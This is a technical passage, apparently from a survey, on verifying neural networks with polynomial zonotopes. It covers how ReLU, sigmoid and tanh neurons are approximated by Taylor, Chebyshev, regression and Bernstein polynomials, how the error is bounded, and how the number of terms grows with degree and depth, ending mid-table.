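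ReLU neurons often need no approximation. If l ≥ 0, the neuron passes its input through unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, its output is 0. Only a neuron whose input can take both signs adds an error. Singh and colleagues found that their zonotope certifier, DeepZ, slows down as the margin on each pixel grows, because more neurons can then receive inputs of both signs and each of these neurons adds a factor.

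The case u ≤ 0 is more complicated in analog circuits. *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes* models networks built as physical circuits, where manufacturing variations change a neuron's output current even when its input is negative. The model describes this output as a degree-3 polynomial in two transistor parameters, which a polynomial zonotope can store directly with the two parameters as dependent factors.

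### Why some error is unavoidable

A higher-degree polynomial can reduce the error, but no degree removes it. Xie and Alanwar prove this for sigmoid using semialgebraic sets, which are sets that finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities can describe, such as discs, polygons and arcs of parabolas.

Every polynomial zonotope is semialgebraic too. The pairs (s, α), where s is the point that the formula produces from the factor values α, form a semialgebraic set because polynomial equations link s to α and inequalities keep each factor between −1 and 1. Deleting the α coordinates leaves the polynomial zonotope. By the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem, deleting coordinates from a semialgebraic set leaves a semialgebraic set.

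No polynomial zonotope, whatever its degree, can equal the graph of the sigmoid, the set of points (x, σ(x)), over an interval, because polynomial zonotopes are semialgebraic and the graph is not. If the graph were semialgebraic, some polynomial equation in x and y would hold at every point on it. Substituting y = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and clearing denominators would then give a polynomial equation for e⁻ˣ with polynomials in x as its coefficients. No such equation exists, because it would limit the growth of the exponential to some power of x. The same holds for tanh, since tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1.

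The purpose of the polynomial is to keep a sigmoid neuron's output linked to its input x. Taken alone, the neuron's outputs fill an interval, which one generator can represent exactly, but that generator would have a new factor with no link to x.

The graph of ReLU consists of two straight segments, so it is semialgebraic and needs a different argument. Every point on it satisfies y(y − x) = 0. If a polynomial zonotope equaled the graph, x and y would both be polynomials in the factors, and the product of y and y − x would be zero for all factor values. A product of two polynomials is zero everywhere only if one of them is zero everywhere. Then either y = 0 or y = x would hold for the whole set, so the set would contain only one of the two segments.

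### A quadratic for ReLU

For a ReLU neuron with l < 0 < u, Kochdumper and colleagues obtain a quadratic from three conditions: g(l) = 0, g′(l) = 0 and g(u) = u. The parabola touches zero at the left end of the interval, with zero slope, and meets ReLU again at the right end. The first two conditions imply that g(x) = a(x − l)² for some number a, and the third gives a = u/(u − l)². Therefore

g(x) = u(x − l)² / (u − l)²

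We find the error by comparing g with ReLU on each side of zero. For negative x, ReLU is 0, so the difference μ(x) − g(x) equals −g(x), which falls from 0 at x = l to −ul²/(u − l)² at x = 0. For positive x, the difference is x − g(x), a downward-opening parabola that returns to 0 at x = u.

What happens between 0 and u depends on which end of the interval is further from zero. If u ≤ |l|, the difference rises all the way to 0 and never becomes positive. If u > |l|, it rises above 0 and peaks at x = (u² + l²)/(2u), where ReLU exceeds g by (u + l)²/(4u). The error bounds are therefore

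- d₁ = −ul²/(u − l)²
- d₂ = (u + l)²/(4u) if u > |l|, and d₂ = 0 otherwise.

### A worked neuron

Let a neuron's input be x = α₁ + α₂, which ranges over [−2, 2]. With l = −2 and u = 2, the formula gives

g(x) = (x + 2)²/8 = x²/8 + x/2 + 1/2

The error lies in [−0.5, 0], which step 6 writes as −0.25 + 0.25β. Substituting α₁ + α₂ for x and adding the error gives the neuron's output:

0.25 + 0.5α₁ + 0.5α₂ + 0.125α₁² + 0.25α₁α₂ + 0.125α₂² + 0.25β

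The neuron adds its inputs before applying the activation function, so the polynomial squares a sum. This produces the term α₁α₂, even though the network itself never multiplies α₁ by α₂. A neuron whose input depends on many factors gets a product for every pair of them, and these products are most of the new terms in a layer.

When α₁ = α₂ = 1, the input is 2 and the formula gives 1.75 + 0.25β, a range of [1.5, 2] that contains the true output, 2. When α₁ = 1 and α₂ = −1, the input is 0 and the range is [0, 0.5], which contains the output, 0. Over all factor values, the set extends from −0.5 to 2, but the part below zero is excess because ReLU never returns a negative number.

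### How loose bounds affect the next layer

Step 2 needs an interval for every neuron, and computing exact bounds of a polynomial zonotope that often would take too long. Kochdumper and colleagues therefore bound each monomial separately, as in the earlier product example. For the output above, this gives [−1.25, 2], while the exact interval is [−0.5, 2].

Suppose a neuron in the next layer receives this output minus 1. Its true input lies in [−1, 1], where the quadratic approximation of ReLU has an error band 0.25 wide. The band widens to 0.36 over the exact range of the polynomial zonotope, [−1.5, 1], and to 0.48 over the term-by-term bounds, [−2.25, 1]. Looser bounds therefore enlarge the next layer's enclosure, even though the same set enters that layer.

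In *Automatic Abstraction Refinement in Neural Network Verification using Sensitivity Analysis*, Ladner and Althoff (2023) reduce this loss by running the network several times. The first run approximates with straight lines only, so for a box of inputs every set is an ordinary zonotope, whose bounds can be computed exactly. Later runs use polynomials of higher degree and keep the tightest bounds found for each neuron in any run. In the example, the straight-line run would give the second neuron the interval [−2, 1], which is tighter than [−2.25, 1]. Reusing bounds is sound because every run's interval contains all values the neuron can actually take, even if it excludes some points of the current enclosure.

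The next layer also squares the error from this one. As in the earlier square of α₁ + 0.1β₁, each product of an independent term with a dependent one gets a new independent factor. Here 0.25β is multiplied by five dependent terms, so the square adds five such factors, which are unrelated to each other and to the original error. Ladner and Althoff avoid this by adding each approximation error as a dependent generator. Its products then stay in the formula as monomials, which increases the number of terms.

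### A straight line instead of a parabola

The linear enclosure of ReLU, which Singh and colleagues introduced for DeepZ, replaces the curve with a line of slope λ and adds a new factor for the error. For any λ between 0 and 1, ReLU lies on or above the line y = λx and touches it at x = 0. The largest gap above this line occurs at one of the two ends of the interval: it is (1 − λ)u at the right end and λ|l| at the left end. Raising λ shrinks the first gap and widens the second, so the band is narrowest where they are equal, at λ = u/(u − l). The enclosure is then

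y = λx + w/2 + (w/2)β, with w = u|l|/(u − l)

where w is the width of the band.

On [−2, 2] the line has slope 0.5 and its band is 1 wide, while the quadratic's is 0.5 wide. No other slope would give a narrower band, so the improvement comes from the curvature of g. The three conditions give a simple formula but do not minimize the error. The quadratic x²/4 + x/2 + 1/8 stays within 0.125 of ReLU on this interval, so its band is only 0.25 wide.

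The quadratic also keeps information that the line loses. Let a second neuron in the same layer receive −α₁ − α₂, and let the next layer add the two outputs. The true sum is |x|, where x = α₁ + α₂. With quadratics, the first-degree terms cancel and leave

x²/4 + 0.5 + 0.25β₁ + 0.25β₂

which lies between x²/4 and x²/4 + 1. With lines, the two slopes cancel and leave 1 + 0.5β₁ + 0.5β₂, which ranges over [0, 2] whatever x is. Both enclosures have the same overall range, but only the quadratic one still shows that the sum is larger when x is far from zero.

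The advantage depends on the interval. The table gives the width of the error band for the closed-form quadratic and for the line:

| Interval [l, u] | Quadratic | Line |
|---|---|---|
| [−2, 2] | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| [−1, 4] | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| [−1, 9] | 1.87 | 0.90 |
| [−1, 99] | 24.26 | 0.99 |
| [−9, 1] | 0.81 | 0.90 |

A line approximates ReLU well on [−1, 9]. The quadratic g must start flat at x = −1 and still reach 9 at x = 9, so it falls below ReLU in between. The gap is largest at x = 41/9, about 4.6, where ReLU exceeds g by 1.78. As u grows, this gap approaches a quarter of u, while the band around the line never becomes wider than |l|.

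Kochdumper and colleagues warn that the closed form loses accuracy when either bound is much larger in magnitude than the other. The loss is more serious when u is larger, because the quadratic becomes worse than the line, though only when u is more than about 4.4 times |l|. When |l| is larger, the quadratic's band is |l|/(u + |l|) times as wide as the line's, so it is always narrower, but the difference shrinks as |l| grows relative to u.

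Which approximation has the smallest error depends on the interval, so Kochdumper and colleagues suggest that a verifier compute several for each neuron and keep the best. CORA, the MATLAB toolbox that contains their method, lets the user choose the type of approximation. According to its *Manual*, by Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues, the 2026 version offers polynomial regression, Taylor series and the linear enclosure of Singh and colleagues.

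### Bounding the error for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh

The closed form comes with its own error formula, but a quadratic g from another method, such as regression, needs a separate error calculation. For ReLU, this calculation is exact. ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so on each part of [l, u] its difference from g is a quadratic, which takes its largest and smallest values either at the ends of the part or where its derivative is zero. The derivative is zero at x = −a₂/(2a₁) for the left part and at x = (1 − a₂)/(2a₁) for the right part. Evaluating the difference at l, 0, u and whichever of these two points lie within their parts gives d₁ and d₂.

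For sigmoid and tanh, setting the derivative of the difference to zero gives an equation such as

1 − tanh²(x) = 2a₁x + a₂

in which x appears both inside and outside the tanh, so in general no formula solves it. Kochdumper and colleagues instead evaluate the difference d(x) = μ(x) − g(x) at evenly spaced points. Unlike samples of a network's inputs, these can support a proof, because the function has only one variable and a known limit on its slope, so it can change only a little from one sample to the next.

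The slope of the sigmoid always lies between 0 and 0.25, and that of tanh between 0 and 1. Call the upper limit m. The slope of g is 2a₁x + a₂, a straight line, so its smallest value p and its largest value q occur at the ends of the interval. The slope of the difference therefore lies between −q and m − p. For a chosen precision δ, the spacing between samples must be at most

δ / max(|q|, |m − p|)

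The difference then changes by at most δ between neighbouring samples. Subtracting δ from the smallest sampled value and adding δ to the largest gives sound bounds. (The paper has q instead of p in the last term, which can make the spacing too wide.) Kochdumper and colleagues use δ = 0.001 in their experiments.

Suppose the quadratic g(x) = 0.5 + 0.25x − 0.03x² approximates the sigmoid on [0, 4]. The slope of g falls from 0.25 to 0.01, so the slope of the difference lies between −0.25 and 0.24. With δ = 0.001, the spacing can be 0.004, which requires 1,001 samples. The difference ranges from about −0.039 to 0.012, and the safety margin of 0.001 on each side increases the width of this range from 0.050 to 0.052. The sampling adds little excess, but the algorithm has to repeat it for every neuron.

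Ladner and Althoff use the same sampling but record only the largest absolute difference, so their error band extends equally far above and below the polynomial. This is as tight as separate bounds only if the polynomial's largest errors above and below the function are equal. The closed-form ReLU quadratic on [−2, 2] is never below ReLU, so a symmetric band around it would be 1 wide instead of 0.5. Shifting the polynomial down by 0.25 would remove the difference.

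If the approximation is a straight line, sigmoid and tanh don't need sampling either. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, needed error bounds that a graphics processor could compute quickly for many neurons at once, because they enclose the network's outputs repeatedly during training. They take the line's slope m from the two ends of the curve, m = (μ(u) − μ(l))/(u − l). The difference can then be largest or smallest only at l, at u, or where the curve has the same slope as the line. For tanh this means solving 1 − tanh²(x) = m, which has the solutions

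x = ± tanh⁻¹(√(1 − m))

For tanh on [−2, 2], the slope is about 0.48, and the solutions are x ≈ ±0.91. The error there is about 0.28 in each direction, so the band is 0.57 wide.

The older linear enclosure by Singh and colleagues uses the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two ends of the interval, which is only 0.07 here, and its band is 1.65 wide. Koller and colleagues prove that their band is never wider than Singh's for any S-shaped activation function, but a narrower band can still give a wider output range. Singh's line is so flat that the enclosure's outputs cover exactly [−0.96, 0.96], the true range of tanh on this interval. Koller's steeper line gives [−1.25, 1.25], which includes values that tanh can never take. However, the steeper line follows the input more closely, which helps when a later layer combines this neuron's output with others that depend on the same factors.

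## Which polynomial to use, and what a higher degree buys

The algorithm for a nonlinear layer accepts any polynomial with a sound error bound, so at a given degree the choice of polynomial affects only how tight the enclosure is. The main candidates are Taylor expansion, regression and Chebyshev expansion. For smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, Taylor expansion works well on narrow input intervals but fails on wide ones, where regression and Chebyshev expansion can keep improving as the degree rises.

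### Three quadratics for one sigmoid neuron

A Taylor expansion uses the function's value and derivatives at a single point, normally the midpoint of the interval [l, u]. Regression evaluates the function at evenly spaced samples and picks the polynomial with the smallest average squared error. Kochdumper and colleagues use 10 samples. A Chebyshev expansion of degree N, in the form that Xie and Alanwar use, matches the function exactly at N + 1 points that cluster towards the ends of the interval. If the midpoint is m and the half-width is w, these points are

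m + w · cos((2j + 1)π / (2N + 2)) for j = 0, 1, …, N

Suppose a sigmoid neuron's input x lies in [0, 4], and write t = x − 2 for the distance from the midpoint. The three methods give these quadratics:

| Method | Quadratic g | Range of σ(x) − g(x) | Width of error band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.881 + 0.105t − 0.040t² | −0.012 to 0.051 | 0.064 |
| Regression | 0.878 + 0.117t − 0.035t² | −0.008 to 0.009 | 0.017 |
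| Chebyshev | 0.881 + 0.118t − 0.036t² | −0.010 to 0.010 | 0.020 |

The Taylor quadratic is the most accurate of the three near x = 2, but its error grows towards the ends of the interval. The band has to cover the largest error in the interval, so the Taylor enclosure is more than three times as wide as the others. Kochdumper and colleagues likewise found that regression usually does better than Taylor expansion for sigmoid and tanh. For ReLU, their closed-form quadratic usually gave tighter enclosures than regression.

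Regression minimises the average squared error, but the width of the enclosure depends on the largest error. Chebyshev expansion doesn't minimise the largest error either, but *Six Myths of Polynomial Interpolation and Quadrature* (Trefethen, 2011) cites a proof that its largest error is at most 2 + (2/π)log(N + 1) times that of the best polynomial of the same degree N. At degree 4 this bound is about 3, and in practice the ratio is usually smaller.

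### Why Taylor expansions fail on wide intervals

The function 1/(1 + 25x²) has a smooth, bell-shaped graph. Its Taylor expansion at 0 is

1 − 25x² + 625x⁴ − 15,625x⁶ + …

where each term is −25x² times the one before. The terms shrink if x lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and grow if it lies outside. At x = 1, the polynomial of degree 10 equals −9,390,024, while the function equals 1/26, or about 0.04.

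On [−1, 1] the polynomial's range is therefore about 9.4 million wide, and the error band adds another 9.4 million on each side. The true range is less than 1 wide, so the enclosure is about 3 × 10⁷ times as wide as the true range, as Xie and Alanwar report. Their Chebyshev enclosure of the same degree is 1.3 times as wide as the true range.

The graph is smooth at x = 0.2, and explaining the limit there requires complex numbers. A complex number a + bi, where i² = −1, can be drawn as a point in a plane, a units across and b units up, with the ordinary numbers along the horizontal axis. The denominator 1 + 25x² is never zero on this axis, but it is zero at x = 0.2i and x = −0.2i, directly above and below x = 0. The function grows without bound near these two points, which are singularities of the type called poles.

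A Taylor expansion about the interval's midpoint converges inside the largest disc centered there that contains no singularity. Here the disc has radius 0.2, so it covers only the middle fifth of the interval.

For a Chebyshev expansion, an ellipse with its foci at the ends of the interval replaces the disc. A flat enough ellipse encloses the interval and excludes a singularity, however close, unless the singularity lies on the interval itself.

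The size of the ellipse determines how fast the error falls. For the interval [−1, 1], Trefethen defines ρ as half the length plus half the height of the largest ellipse with no singularities inside it, and the error falls roughly as ρ⁻ᴺ. An ellipse through 0.2i has half-height 0.2 and half-length √(1 + 0.2²) = 1.02, so ρ is 1.22 and each extra degree removes about 18 per cent of the error. The error keeps falling, but slowly, and Trefethen needs degree 182 to reproduce this function to 15 digits.

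### The largest interval each expansion can handle

Let d be the distance from the midpoint to the nearest singularity, and let tol be the largest approximation error a user will accept. The error of a Taylor polynomial of degree N behaves roughly like (w/d)ᴺ. Setting this equal to tol gives the largest half-width that meets the tolerance:

w = d · tol^(1/N)

Since tol is less than 1, tol^(1/N) is also less than 1 and approaches 1 as N grows. The half-width therefore approaches d at high degree but cannot exceed it. If the half-width is larger than d, raising the degree increases the error.

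Xie and Alanwar prove this limit for functions whose nearest singularities are a pair of simple poles, which includes sigmoid, tanh and 1/(1 + x²). They split the function into a part containing these poles and a remainder whose singularities are further away. The first part is a geometric series, so its Taylor error has an exact formula, and this error grows as (w/d)ᴺ⁺¹. The remainder's error grows more slowly, so it cannot cancel the first part's error.

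For a Chebyshev expansion with a singularity directly above the midpoint, the rate is

ρ = d/w + √(1 + d²/w²)

which is greater than 1 for every w. Some degree is therefore enough for any width, and for very wide intervals the required degree grows roughly in proportion to w/d. If w = 2d, each extra degree roughly doubles the Taylor error, but multiplies the Chebyshev error by about 0.62.

The sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) has singularities where e⁻ˣ = −1, and those nearest to 0 are at ±πi. Its Taylor series at 0 therefore does not converge throughout an interval centered at 0 with a half-width above π. For tanh, the limit is π/2.

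Controllers often use a sigmoid gate σ(x/τ) to blend two modes of operation, and a lower temperature τ makes the switch between them sharper. The gate's nearest poles lie at height πτ, so if the interval's midpoint is a distance m from the switching point, the limit is d = √(m² + π²τ²). This limit is smallest at m = 0, where the controller switches modes. There it equals πτ, which is only 0.79 for τ = 0.25.

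Xie and Alanwar compare the largest errors for the ordinary sigmoid on [−4, 4], which is slightly wider than the Taylor limit:

| Degree | Taylor | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 64 | 1.6 million | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

A sigmoid's output always lies between 0 and 1, so the Taylor polynomial is nearly useless here even at degree 4.

They also measured the largest half-width that keeps the proven error below 10⁻⁶ for a sigmoid centred on its switching point. For Taylor expansions, this half-width was 2.2 times the formula's value at degree 4, 1.07 times at degree 16 and 1.02 times at degree 32, so the formula is accurate only at high degree. The Chebyshev half-width passed π at about degree 19 and reached 1.63π at degree 32. Raising the degree by another 50 per cent, to 48, widened the interval by only 11 per cent, to a half-width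 of 1.81π.

Most of the experiments use degree 4. At this degree, the size of the errors near the limit matters more than the limit itself. When w = d, the true Taylor error is 22 times the Chebyshev error for the sigmoid and 41 times for 1/(1 + x²).

### Regression compared with Chebyshev

These results show that Chebyshev expansion works better than Taylor expansion, but Xie and Alanwar did not test regression, which many polynomial zonotope verifiers already use for neurons. In the quadratic example above, regression was slightly better than Chebyshev expansion.

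In their closest test, the polynomial with the smallest average squared error over a disc of inputs gave an output set with 1.22 times the true area. On a square of inputs, the Chebyshev set for the same function had 1.17 times the true area. They conclude that least-squares fits of smooth functions also converge quickly. The practical advantage of Chebyshev expansion is that a formula bounds its error in advance, while a regression fit needs a separate calculation, such as the sampling described earlier.

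Regression can become unreliable when the degree is high and there are few samples. A polynomial that passes through evenly spaced samples can oscillate strongly near the ends of the interval, which is called Runge's phenomenon. According to *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions* (2016), a least-squares fit to evenly spaced samples is stable if its degree is at most half the square root of the number of samples. By this rule, degree 5 needs 100 samples and degree 10 needs 400. The rule is cautious at low degrees, since a quadratic fit to 10 samples is slightly over the limit and still worked well in the example.

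Adding evenly spaced samples reduces the error only gradually. *Optimal sampling rates for approximating analytic functions from pointwise samples* (2016) reports that no stable method can make the error fall faster than exponentially in the square root of the number of samples. In tests on 1/(1 + 25x²) and |x|, *On the stability and accuracy of least squares approximations* (2011) found that fits stay accurate up to much higher degrees when the samples cluster towards the ends of the interval, as Chebyshev points do, than when they are evenly spaced.

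This is a minor obstacle for a verifier, because an activation function has one input and takes little compute to evaluate, so a few hundred samples are practical.

### Slow progress at the kink in ReLU

ReLU has a kink at zero, which slows down every polynomial method. A Taylor expansion at a non-zero midpoint gives either 0 or x, depending on the side, and at zero it doesn't exist. Chebyshev expansion loses its geometric convergence because the kink lies on the interval and therefore inside every ellipse around it.

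For functions with a kink, such as |x| and ReLU, the error of even the best polynomial falls slowly as the degree rises. De la Vallée Poussin proved in 1908 that the smallest achievable error for |x| on [−1, 1] is at most a constant divided by the degree, and Bernstein proved in 1912 that no faster rate is possible, as *Approximation of Univariate Functions* recounts. The same rate holds for ReLU, which equals (x + |x|)/2. In Trefethen's example, |x − 1/4|, the best polynomial of degree 100 still has an error of 0.0027. For ReLU on [−2, 2], the best quadratic has an error of 0.125, and reducing this tenfold takes a degree of more than 20. For the sigmoid, which is smooth, going from degree 4 to degree 8 on [−4, 4] reduces the Chebyshev error 17-fold.

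The verifier in *POLAR* (2021) uses Bernstein polynomials, which exist for any continuous function. A Bernstein polynomial is a weighted average of the function's values at evenly spaced points, with weights that change with x. For ReLU on [−2, 2], the values at −2, 0 and 2 give the quadratic (x + 2)²/8. Kochdumper and colleagues' closed-form quadratic is the same here, and the two quadratics agree on any input interval [l, u] where u ≤ |l|.

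The Bernstein polynomial of ReLU never falls below ReLU, and the gap between them is largest at zero, so *POLAR* can bound the error with a single evaluation. It computes the polynomial's value at zero, shifts the polynomial down by half that value, and adds an error band whose total width equals the full value. A later version, *POLAR-Express* (2023), has a special procedure for ReLU that gave tighter enclosures in one comparison and cut the running time from 7.1 to 1.8 seconds.

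Bernstein polynomials improve even more slowly at a kink than the best polynomials. On [−2, 2], the error band for ReLU is 0.5 wide at degree 2, 0.375 at degree 4 and 0.27 at degree 8, so quadrupling the degree does not quite halve it. Xie and Alanwar state that the error falls in inverse proportion to the degree for any function with a bounded slope, but that rate requires a smoother function than ReLU. For the sigmoid on [−4, 4], they measured a Bernstein error of 0.092 at degree 4 and 0.010 at degree 64, which is much less accurate than Chebyshev.

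### Tests on control systems

Xie and Alanwar built two versions of a polynomial zonotope verifier that differ only in whether they use Taylor or Chebyshev expansions. They recorded their predictions before running the experiments. They checked every enclosure in the control experiments against 200,000 random samples and all corners of the input set, and found no violations. The proofs apply to a discrete-time model and don't cover the continuous motion between steps.

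For each system, they searched for the largest set of starting states that a version could follow to the end of the run. The table gives the Chebyshev half-width divided by the Taylor half-width at degree 4:

| System | Nonlinear part | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol and Duffing oscillators | polynomial | 1.000 |
| Planetary orbit | singularity on the real axis | 1.02 |
| Cruise control | tanh network | 1.05 |
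| Pendulum | sine | 1.07–1.16 |
| Oscillator with gated damping | sigmoid gate | 1.09–1.16 |
| Oscillator with rational damping | 1/(1 + x²) | 1.11–1.22 |
| TORA, an oscillating cart | sigmoid and tanh networks | 1.25–1.67 |

The Taylor and Chebyshev versions gave identical numbers in 280 paired runs on the two polynomial systems, because neither has to approximate anything there. The sine has no singularities, so its Taylor expansion converges everywhere and the Chebyshev version can gain at most a factor of 2.

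Small differences in this ratio can decide whether a proof succeeds. For the two damped oscillators, the proof had to show that every coordinate stays within 3.2 of zero for 100 steps and ends within 0.5. The Taylor and Chebyshev versions both proved this for moderate starting sets. For larger ones, the Taylor enclosure blew up at step 17 with rational damping and at step 21 with the gate, while the Chebyshev version completed both proofs.

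In the TORA benchmark, the choice between Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials matters only when the initial uncertainty is large. For the published starting set, the two enclosures agree to eight significant digits. With a sigmoid network, the Taylor version failed once the starting set was 76 times as wide as published, and the Chebyshev version failed at 102 times.

These gains are much smaller than the error of a single neuron would suggest, because the verifier stores approximation errors as a box, with one interval for each coordinate, and encloses them in a new box at every step. Each box adds points that the system cannot reach, and the next step propagates them. On the gated system at degree 8 and above, the random simulations stayed within a region at most 1 wide and eventually shrank to a point, while both enclosures exploded once the box was about 1 wide. In this case the box causes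 the limit, so a better polynomial cannot remove it. Xie and Alanwar leave a representation that avoids this limit to future work.

An earlier round of their experiments showed larger gains, with closed-loop ratios of 1.33 to 1.38, but the Taylor version in that round used error bounds 9 to 30 times larger than the true errors on gates. Tightening these bounds reduced the ratios to between 1.09 and 1.22, so part of the apparent benefit of a better polynomial came from a better error bound.

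### Tests on classifiers

For single layers of 16 tanh neurons with random weights, Chebyshev's advantage over Taylor grew as the neurons' input ranges widened. At a half-width of 0.5, the Taylor enclosure was 1.02 times as wide as the Chebyshev one. At 2, which is above the limit of 1.57 for tanh, it was 3.1 times as wide, and at 6 it was 45.7 times as wide. After two to four layers, the ratio settled at about 1.3. A verifier could limit the extra width in a single layer by falling back on tanh's exact output range, but it would then lose the links between neurons.

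Xie and Alanwar then trained tanh classifiers on points from a three-armed spiral and measured the share of the input plane where each version failed to prove that the label stays constant within a given margin. For a network with six hidden layers, the shares were:

| Margin | Taylor | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 19.1% | 18.0% |
| 0.12 | 35.9% | 31.2% |
| 0.18 | 58.0% | 52.0% |

Splitting each input set in two can make up for a worse polynomial. On a network with three hidden layers and a margin of 0.12, the Taylor version failed on 24.7 per cent of the plane and the Chebyshev version on 23.6 per cent. Splitting reduced the Taylor figure to 22.1 per cent but doubled the computation. Splitting can also be applied to the Chebyshev version.

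The difference between Chebyshev and Taylor enclosures was also modest for images of handwritten digits. The test changed each whole image using one factor for brightness and one for contrast. On average, Chebyshev enclosures proved robustness over a range 1.12 times as large as Taylor enclosures did. They proved it over the full contrast range for 58 of 60 digits, compared with 52 for Taylor. Interval arithmetic did not prove robustness for any of the 60.

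### When a higher degree helps, and when it does not

A higher degree tightens the enclosure when the activation function is smooth, its inputs cover a wide interval and the polynomial fits the whole interval. Ladner and Althoff show this for regression on a small random sigmoid network, where the output enclosure tightens with each increase in degree from 1 to 5. They also prove that the enclosure converges to the true output set as the degree rises, if the sampling becomes ever finer and the number of generators is unlimited.

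Using quadratic instead of linear approximations in just one layer can be enough to complete a proof. Ladner and Althoff tried to prove that a quadrotor controlled by a neural network settles at its target height within five seconds. With linear approximations in every layer, the enclosure grew uncontrollably after a few time steps. Raising the first nonlinear layer to degree 2 completed the proof. They also tested robustness on ten images of digits, increasing the margin on each pixel until linear approximations could no longer prove it. Higher degrees in selected layers still proved robustness at that margin.

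A higher degree changes almost nothing if the approximation error is already negligible, as it is for polynomial systems, for ReLU neurons whose inputs have only one sign, and for smooth neurons with narrow inputs, such as those in the published TORA benchmark. It also helps little if most of the excess comes from another source, such as the error box. On the spiral classifiers, raising the Chebyshev degree above 4 changed the unproven share by only about one percentage point.

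A higher degree makes the enclosure worse if a Taylor expansion has to cover an interval beyond its limit. With the tanh network on TORA, the Taylor version handled starting sets up to 116 times the published width at degree 4, but only 109 times at degree 8. For ReLU, the closed-form quadratic is worse than a line when u is much larger than |l|.

Even a good polynomial can enlarge the set if it creates so many terms that the verifier has to remove generators. Ladner and Althoff allowed up to a million generators, and some of their enclosures still became extremely large after such a reduction. In deep networks, raising the degree only in selected layers gave them tighter results than raising it in every layer, and was up to a thousand times faster. Part of this gain came from reusing earlier bounds, which the simpler method of raising the degree everywhere did not do. Kochdumper and colleagues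 limited the number of terms on the aircraft networks by choosing the degrees by hand, with quadratics in the first two layers and straight lines in the rest.

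## How the number of terms grows with degree and depth

Each nonlinear layer multiplies existing monomials to make new ones, and every new monomial needs its own generator. The number of possible monomials depends on the number of factors and the highest degree. Every layer with a quadratic approximation doubles that degree, so the number of terms can grow from ten to millions in a few layers.

### Counting the possible monomials

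We can count the monomials of degree at most μ in p factors by representing each one as a row of μ dots and p bars. The dots before the first bar give the power of α₁, those between the first and second bars give the power of α₂, and so on. Any dots after the last bar are unused. With two factors and μ = 3, the row • | • | • represents α₁α₂, and • • | | • represents α₁².

Every row gives exactly one monomial, and every monomial has exactly one row. A row has μ + p positions, and p of them hold bars, so the number of monomials is

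C(μ + p, p) = (μ + p)! / (μ! · p!)

For two factors and degree 2, this gives six, including the constant 1, whose generator is the centre.

At a fixed degree μ, the number of monomials grows roughly as p^μ/μ!, where p is the number of factors. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 factors if each pixel can vary separately. This gives 785 monomials up to degree 1, 308,505 up to degree 2, 80,931,145 up to degree 3 and almost 16 billion up to degree 4. Xie and Alanwar used only two factors, brightness and contrast, which give 15 monomials up to degree 4, so their verifier could store all of them. They note that separate noise on each pixel would require a sparse representation.

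### What sparse storage saves

With p = 20 and μ = 10, the formula gives C(30, 20) = 30,045,015, which is the size of the full list in Kochdumper's example with 20 terms. The full list is this long even if the set contains only one monomial, such as α₂₀¹⁰, which the sparse form represents with a single generator.

Kochdumper and Althoff illustrate the same figure with the product α₁ · … · α₁₉ · α₂₀¹⁰. This monomial has total degree 29, not 10, so a full list that included it would have C(49, 20), or about 28 trillion, entries, far more than that figure.

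Sparse storage helps only if most of the possible monomials are absent, and a fully connected layer tends to produce all of them. Suppose a neuron's input is w₁α₁ + … + wₚαₚ, where every weight is nonzero. Its μ-th power contains every monomial of degree μ, because each coefficient is a positive integer times a product of nonzero weights. A monomial is absent only if a weight is exactly zero or another term cancels it exactly.

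Once all the monomials are present, the sparse form takes more memory than the full list. Both store the same generators, but the sparse form also stores p exponents for each one.

A network's pattern of connections can exclude many monomials. If each neuron in the first layer receives only a 3-by-3 patch of the 784-pixel image, a quadratic approximation multiplies two pixels only when some patch contains both. That leaves 10,155 monomials, about 3 per cent of the 308,505 possible ones. Fewer are excluded in later layers, where each neuron depends on a larger part of the image.

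### One quadratic layer

Suppose a set has h dependent and q independent generators, and a layer applies the quadratic g(x) = a₁x² + a₂x + a₃ to each neuron. The method of Kochdumper and colleagues produces the following terms:

| Source of the new terms | Dependent | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Original terms, rescaled | h | q |
| Squares of terms | h | q |
| Products of two different terms of the same type | h(h − 1)/2 | q(q − 1)/2 |
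| Products of a dependent and an independent term | – | hq |
| Total | h(h + 3)/2 | q + hq + q(q + 1)/2 |

Each neuron whose approximation is not exact then adds one more independent generator for its error.

The two totals add up to N(N + 3)/2, where N = h + q, so moving a generator from one group to the other does not change the total number of generators that a quadratic layer creates. Independent generators need less memory and computation because they have no exponents to store or compare, but they cannot merge with other terms later.

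The number of neurons in a layer affects the number of terms only through the error terms. All neurons in a layer share one exponent matrix, so a wider layer makes each generator longer without adding monomials. For the same reason, the highest degree any neuron uses determines the number of monomials for the whole layer. Ladner and Althoff note that once one neuron has a cubic approximation, using cubics for the other neurons in the layer adds no more generators.

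For the aircraft networks, if all five inputs are uncertain and each of the 50 neurons in a layer adds an error, the counts without merging or order reduction are:

| Stage | Dependent | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 5 | 0 |
| After one quadratic layer | 20 | 50 |
| After two quadratic layers | 230 | 2,375 |
| After three quadratic layers | 26,795 | 3,370,175 |
| After two quadratic layers and one linear one | 230 | 2,425 |

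Kochdumper and colleagues switched to linear approximations after two quadratic layers. A third quadratic layer could have raised the total number of generators from about 2,600 to 3.4 million. Linear approximations create no products, so each layer that uses them adds at most 50 generators. Kochdumper and colleagues therefore suggest them as an alternative to order reduction in deep networks.

These counts apply to a polynomial of a single input. Multiplying two different sets with h₁ and h₂ generators creates on the order of h₁h₂ terms (*Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features*, 2024).

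### Each layer multiplies the degree

If the outputs of one layer are quadratics in the factors, squaring them in the next layer gives degree 4, and a third quadratic layer gives degree 8. In general, polynomials of degree d in L successive layers give a total degree of d^L. The set can then contain up to C(d^L + p, p) monomials. For ten input factors, the numbers are:

| Layers | Degree with quadratics | Monomials | Degree with cubics | Monomials |
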